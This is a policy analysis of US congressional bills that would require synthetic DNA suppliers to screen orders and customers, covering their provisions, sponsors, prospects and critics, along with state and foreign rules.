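A law covering every seller of synthetic DNA would be the hardest test of the agreement so far, because it would bind people who never joined it. Scientists could decline to sign the protein designers' pledge, and a supplier can avoid NSTM-6 by selling only to customers without federal grants. A general law would require screening even by companies that consider it a waste of money. Members of both parties have proposed such a law, but Congress had not passed one by mid-November 2026.

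### Two bills in one week

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anna Eshoo, then a Democratic representative from California, wrote a letter urging the White House to address biosecurity risks caused by AI (Mehta and Hopkins). In July 2023 she and Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, which ARI (2026) treats as the first proposal for mandatory screening. According to AEI, the bill would have established mandatory protocols and a system for verifying compliance, and restricted which suppliers federal agencies could buy from.

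Three days earlier, Senators John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, had introduced a much milder bill, the *Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act*. It gave HHS a year to update its voluntary guidance, which HHS did that October anyway. The bipartisan bill placed no duty on suppliers, unlike the later one, whose lead sponsors were both Democrats.

Guidance continued to attract broader support. In April 2024, five Republicans and five Democrats led a letter asking OSTP for strong guidance on synthetic DNA, according to the office of Congresswoman Julia Brownley, the California Democrat who organized it. OSTP published its Framework 19 days later.

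Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions on screening from 2022 to early 2026, compared with three from 2006 to 2018. The 18 are strategies, letters, reports, executive orders and bills, and the only statute in their table is a 2022 California law. According to CalMatters, it requires the California State University, and requests the University of California, to develop guidance on buying from suppliers that take precautions against misuse.

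### What Cotton and Klobuchar proposed

Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) on January 29. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require private companies to screen.

The bill covers anyone who makes DNA or RNA and sells it to people in the United States, and anyone who makes synthesis machines and sells or distributes them there. Foreign companies that ship to American customers would have to comply, regardless of who funds the customers' research. The bill mentions resellers of machines, but it may not cover businesses that resell DNA made by someone else. It does not cover sales by American suppliers to customers abroad.

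The Department of Commerce would have a year to write the rules. Suppliers would have to screen orders for sequences on an official list and verify each customer's identity and legitimacy. They would also need to be able to send information about suspect orders to a shared system, to help detect buyers who split an order among several companies. The system would have to preserve privacy, and customer information in it would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

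The secretary of commerce would decide what goes on the list of sequences of concern, after consulting other agencies, industry and academic researchers. Members of the public could recommend changes. An expedited procedure would add sequences provisionally, perhaps using software that scans the scientific literature. The bill gives priority to sequences that could be used to create a pandemic pathogen, but it lets the Commerce Department set the minimum length of DNA.

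Auditors would check how suppliers had handled orders and customers, and testers would try at random intervals to get past the screening. A supplier that failed would have a grace period to fix the problem before losing its approved status. The attorney general could sue violators, and a court could order them to stop or award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against an organization, adjusted for inflation. The text is unclear on whether those ceilings apply to each order or to a whole case. If they apply to a whole case, a large company could pay the penalty fairly easily, but it might put a small one out of business.

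Several provisions are meant to limit the burden. Suppliers could offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a record of legitimacy. For clearly harmless products, they could skip customer checks but would still have to check the sequence. They could also ask the government for help with ambiguous results.

NIST would test suppliers' methods for accuracy and reliability, evaluate sequences people recommend for the list, and build prototype software that predicts what a sequence does. The bill authorizes no money for this work, so it has the same weakness as NSTM-6, whose testing also depends on NIST's budget.

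The rest of S. 3741 goes well beyond DNA orders. NIST would set up a "governance sandbox" to test safety tools and forms of oversight before they become permanent. OSTP would have 90 days to assess all federal oversight of biosecurity and laboratory safety and plan improvements, including merging overlapping authorities. The drafters call screening a "stopgap" until the government has a comprehensive strategy. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) were most interested in this broader reform in their commentary for the Federation of American Scientists, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*. They see the bill as a practical first step for a country that still lacks "clear, accountable oversight for biological risks".

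### Support without the word AI

S. 3741 never uses the term "artificial intelligence". It refers only to a growing "ability to design novel nucleic acid sequences", a phrase people can accept whether they worry about chatbots or reckless virologists.

The sponsors emphasized different dangers. Klobuchar wanted companies to "know who their customers are" and how they would use genetic material, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton. Cotton had been warning about China. Mehta and Hopkins write that federal agents' discovery of an illegal laboratory near Las Vegas, run by Chinese nationals, led to calls for tighter biosecurity, especially for Chinese suppliers. They cite a Fox News interview in which Cotton used the case to make that argument.

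Cotton's office listed endorsements from the NSCEB, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, and four companies. Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks are established biotechnology firms, while Aclid sells screening software and would gain customers from a mandate. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) also welcomed the bill, noting that many leading American firms already follow the standards it would set.

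The signatories of the June letter would still need to ask for an amendment. They wanted suppliers to keep records of orders, which S. 3741 does not explicitly require, although Commerce could probably require records for its audits. The bill also omits the direct reports to the FBI that the White House added in November. ARI notes that President Trump's order of May 2025 requested legislation, so the bill does not defy the administration.

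### A House companion and a bill that passed

H.R. 10197 was introduced seven months later, on August 31, to improve "the security of nucleic acid synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce", according to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page *H.R. 10197* (2026). The House sent it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Its sponsors are probably August Pfluger, a Texas Republican who co-led the 2024 letter to OSTP, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* attributes a "narrower House bill" to them but doesn't give its number.

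Negotiators would first have to settle the difference in scope. The sandbox and the reorganization of federal oversight are the easiest parts of S. 3741 to drop, since screening could work without them, but Evans and colleagues would lose much of what they liked. NTI has proposed that a merged bill cover resellers as well as makers, and sales to foreign as well as American customers, which would close the gaps in the Senate definition. Commerce would write rules within a year and review them every two years, as in S. 3741. NIST would verify screeners, including their ability to detect AI-designed sequences.

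Lawmakers would also have to decide how the law relates to NSTM-6, which did not exist when either bill was introduced. S. 3741 would replace earlier federal guidance only where that guidance is voluntary, and compliance with NSTM-6 is a condition of funding. Suppliers could therefore end up with two federal lists of dangerous sequences, both from the Department of Commerce, unless Congress merged them.

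The House has passed a different bill. Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, and Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, introduced the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act in April 2025. The bill's amended text, *H.R. 3029* (2026), provides $5 million a year for NIST to develop standards and convene a consortium of companies and researchers. The House approved it in July 2026 under a procedure that leaders use for uncontroversial bills and that requires a two-thirds majority. According to the Congressional Record, a speaker in the debate said the bill "does not create a new regulatory regime". The House Science Committee also promoted it as biosecurity without regulation.

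| Bill | Main sponsors | Would suppliers have to screen? | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act, 2023 | Hickenlooper (D), Budd (R) | No | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Securing Gene Synthesis Act, 2023 | Eshoo (D), Markey (D) | Yes | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| H.R. 3029, 2025 | Salinas (D), McCormick (R) | No | Passed the House in July 2026 |
| S. 3741, 2026 | Cotton (R), Klobuchar (D) | Yes | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee |
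| H.R. 10197, 2026 | Probably Pfluger (R), Houlahan (D) | Yes, in the merged version NTI wants | Sent to the House Energy and Commerce Committee |

H.R. 3029 is useful because no screening mandate can work without good tests. But suppliers that do not want to screen can ignore it, and it is the only one of the five bills known to have passed either chamber.

### The end of the 119th Congress

S. 3741 started slowly. In April, AIP (2026), the American Institute of Physics' policy news service, listed its introduction as the only action on the bill and Klobuchar as the only cosponsor. ChinaTalk later described it as working its way through the Senate, which may have overstated its progress.

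House committees have held hearings on the subject, but these were general oversight. In December 2025, before either bill existed, a subcommittee of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce examined biosecurity at the intersection of AI and biology. Its chairman, the Pennsylvania Republican John Joyce, said the government must keep assessing whether "current safeguards and reporting systems are adequate", according to the committee's summary of the hearing (2025). McCormick's subcommittee held a hearing on September 16, 2026. The House Science Committee's *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity* (2026) framed it as a matter of American leadership in "a global race".

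Small bills with bipartisan support often become law as part of the annual defense authorization act, which Congress nearly always passes. Congress created the NSCEB that way, and in December 2025 it used the act to restrict purchases from some foreign biotechnology firms. A screening mandate would fit in the act as a national security measure. But when NTI wrote about the two bills on November 12, it aimed for enactment early in the next Congress.

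The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill, including H.R. 3029, lapses if it has not passed both chambers by then. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text the next day, but it gets a new number and goes back to committee, where the members and priorities may have changed. Even if NTI's timetable holds, Commerce would then have a year to write its rules, so suppliers would probably not have to comply before 2028. The June letter asked Congress to act in its current session.

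### Why agreement has not produced a law

Mehta and Hopkins explain the burst of activity since 2022 with the political scientist John Kingdon's theory of policy windows. In this theory, a new policy becomes possible when people recognize a problem, have a workable solution, and find the politics favorable at the same time. Mehta and Hopkins think all three conditions now hold for screening, and that bipartisan support may be enough to overcome gridlock in Congress, though it has not done so yet.

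The division of work among committees is part of the trouble. In the House, the Science Committee oversees NIST, while Energy and Commerce handles most regulation of private business. A bill that only funds research can go through the Science Committee, as H.R. 3029 did. A mandate that relies on NIST's tests concerns both committees, and either chairman can delay it. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such conflicts endanger even bipartisan bills, at a time when Congress is enacting fewer laws than ever. They add that cuts to staff and budgets have stalled biosecurity work at HHS, which wrote the earlier guidance.

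Delay also hurts no one in an obvious way. The large suppliers already screen, their competitors save money by not screening, and voters have no recent attack to blame on Congress. NSTM-6 may have reduced the pressure further, since legislators can now say that the White House has dealt with the problem. Private money funds roughly a quarter of the research, but NSTM-6 could miss a larger share of synthetic DNA orders, since drug companies are among the biggest buyers, according to Mehta and Hopkins.

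Mehta and Hopkins also worry about regulatory capture, in which a rule ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. A large supplier can spread the cost of lawyers, audits and software over many more orders than a small one. If established firms also help to write the rules, they could raise the cost of entering the market and justify this as security. Mehta and Hopkins propose developing a competitive industry of outside screening services, based on public NIST standards, so that a small supplier can buy screening instead of building its own system. They caution that requiring such services too soon could shrink the market, but think the tests are now mature enough.

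They also fear that the rules will become outdated. S. 3741 bases its screening requirement on a list, and software that checks for listed sequences may miss sequences designed by AI tools. The bill provides for quick additions to the list and a review of the rules at least every two years. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) had recommended that Congress create a permanent updating process, so that the rules could change without another law. But frequent revision makes the cost of compliance harder to predict, and Congress would be giving Commerce a large decision that Congress cannot yet describe. A supplier can reasonably support screening and still hesitate to accept such open-ended rules. Mehta and Hopkins say that the details matter to industry, citing confidential conversations with the leaders of two industry groups, so the reservations themselves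 are not public.

### Distrust of federal control

Some opponents object to the principle of regulating DNA synthesis. Jon Fleetwood, who publishes a newsletter on Substack, attacked S. 3741 in *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*. He argues that scientists need the same sequences to build a dangerous virus and to develop the vaccine against it, so whoever regulates synthesis has power over both the threat and the response. He also notes that emergency powers end with the emergency, whereas this system would be permanent, and that officials could expand the list quickly.

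Fleetwood quotes the bill accurately but exaggerates what it would do. Commerce would not own the sequences or license the people who buy them, and the bill does not order suppliers to refuse sales to legitimate customers. His point about the list is better. The bill puts no time limit on provisional additions and gives customers no way to appeal when a supplier turns down an order. Someone who rejects his general outlook could still want a time limit and an appeals process.

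Distrust of pathogen research can lead to either position. Richard Ebright distrusts it and signed the June letter, whereas Fleetwood seems to trust the federal overseers even less than the laboratories. A sponsor cannot win Fleetwood over with stricter enforcement, because he objects to enforcement itself.

### The burden on small firms and laboratories

Some opponents object to the cost of screening, and S. 3741 only partly addresses their concern. The bill offers small suppliers help with ambiguous orders and a grace period after a failed test, but it does not exempt them because of their size. That is defensible, because an attacker would look for an exempt company. Free screening software can reduce the expense, but a company still needs people to review difficult customers and represent it in audits.

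The bill's expedited review would favor universities and add to the disadvantage new companies and community laboratories already face in customer screening. The bill allows the Commerce Department to accept other evidence of legitimacy, which could reduce the problem, but does not require it to do so.

Supporters on the right reply that a mandate would help the market. Anemone Franz made this case for AEI in February 2026, in a piece whose title presents universal screening as protection for American biotechnology. If every firm had to screen, careful firms would no longer lose orders to careless ones. Mehta and Hopkins cite a precedent from medicine, where strict Food and Drug Administration standards created early demand for companies that test drugs on behalf of manufacturers. American testing firms gained a lead that they later used abroad. Nearly all the companies that sell DNA screening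 services are already American, so a strict domestic rule might give them a similar advantage.

The argument about undercutting is convincing for suppliers that already screen. The argument about exports is more speculative, since foreign governments may prefer their own standards. It also has little appeal for small suppliers that will be buying those services. But it gives conservative legislators a reason unrelated to AI or to trust in federal scientists to vote for the bill.

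It is harder to amend a bill to meet Rob Carlson's objection that controls on a widely distributed technology create perverse incentives. If buyers moved to unscreened foreign suppliers or made DNA themselves, a mandate could burden honest firms without stopping dangerous ones. Mehta and Hopkins answer the concern about foreign suppliers by pointing to the size of the American market, which accounts for roughly 30% to 40% of synthetic DNA purchases worldwide. If foreign suppliers that want those customers screened all their orders, an American law might reduce the risk from about half of global orders. The risk that buyers would make DNA themselves depends on how well officials control synthesis machines.

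### California, New York and the question of one rule

State legislators have introduced screening bills without waiting for Congress, Alex Bores in the New York Assembly in January 2025 and Marc Berman in California in February 2026. Berman's bill, AB 1864, would bar suppliers and makers of benchtop machines from selling in the state unless they follow the 2024 federal Framework. The California Senate Committee on Health's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026), an analysis for a hearing in June, gives a maximum civil penalty of $1,000. That is far less than the penalty in the federal proposal, though a company that values its reputation might still comply.

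AB 1864 also shows how quickly a rule can go out of date. According to a later analysis for the California Legislature, revisions to the federal Framework would not apply unless legislators expressly adopted them. In November the White House replaced the Framework with NSTM-6, so a state that enacted this version would be requiring suppliers to follow a document the federal government had abandoned. The drafters had a good reason for the clause, since without it federal officials could change Californian law, but it means only the legislature can update the standard.

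Gammack, who warned against a patchwork of state rules, supports S. 3741 as a step in the right direction. But the bill does not specify whether it would override state laws, so courts would have to decide whether stricter or merely different state rules could stand. Industry would presumably like Congress to block such rules. Legislators in California or New York have reason to resist that, particularly if the federal rule is weak or the next administration neglects it.

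### Rules abroad

Other governments are not far ahead of the United States. Britain published screening guidance for suppliers and users in October 2024, but it is voluntary. The European Commission proposed a binding rule in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. Every business that makes or sells synthetic nucleic acids in the European Union would have to screen orders, member states would audit suppliers according to risk, and penalties could reach 5% of a company's annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would also make screening mandatory, but it stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. If the European timetable holds and Congress takes longer, American suppliers that sell in Europe may have to obey a European mandate before an American one.
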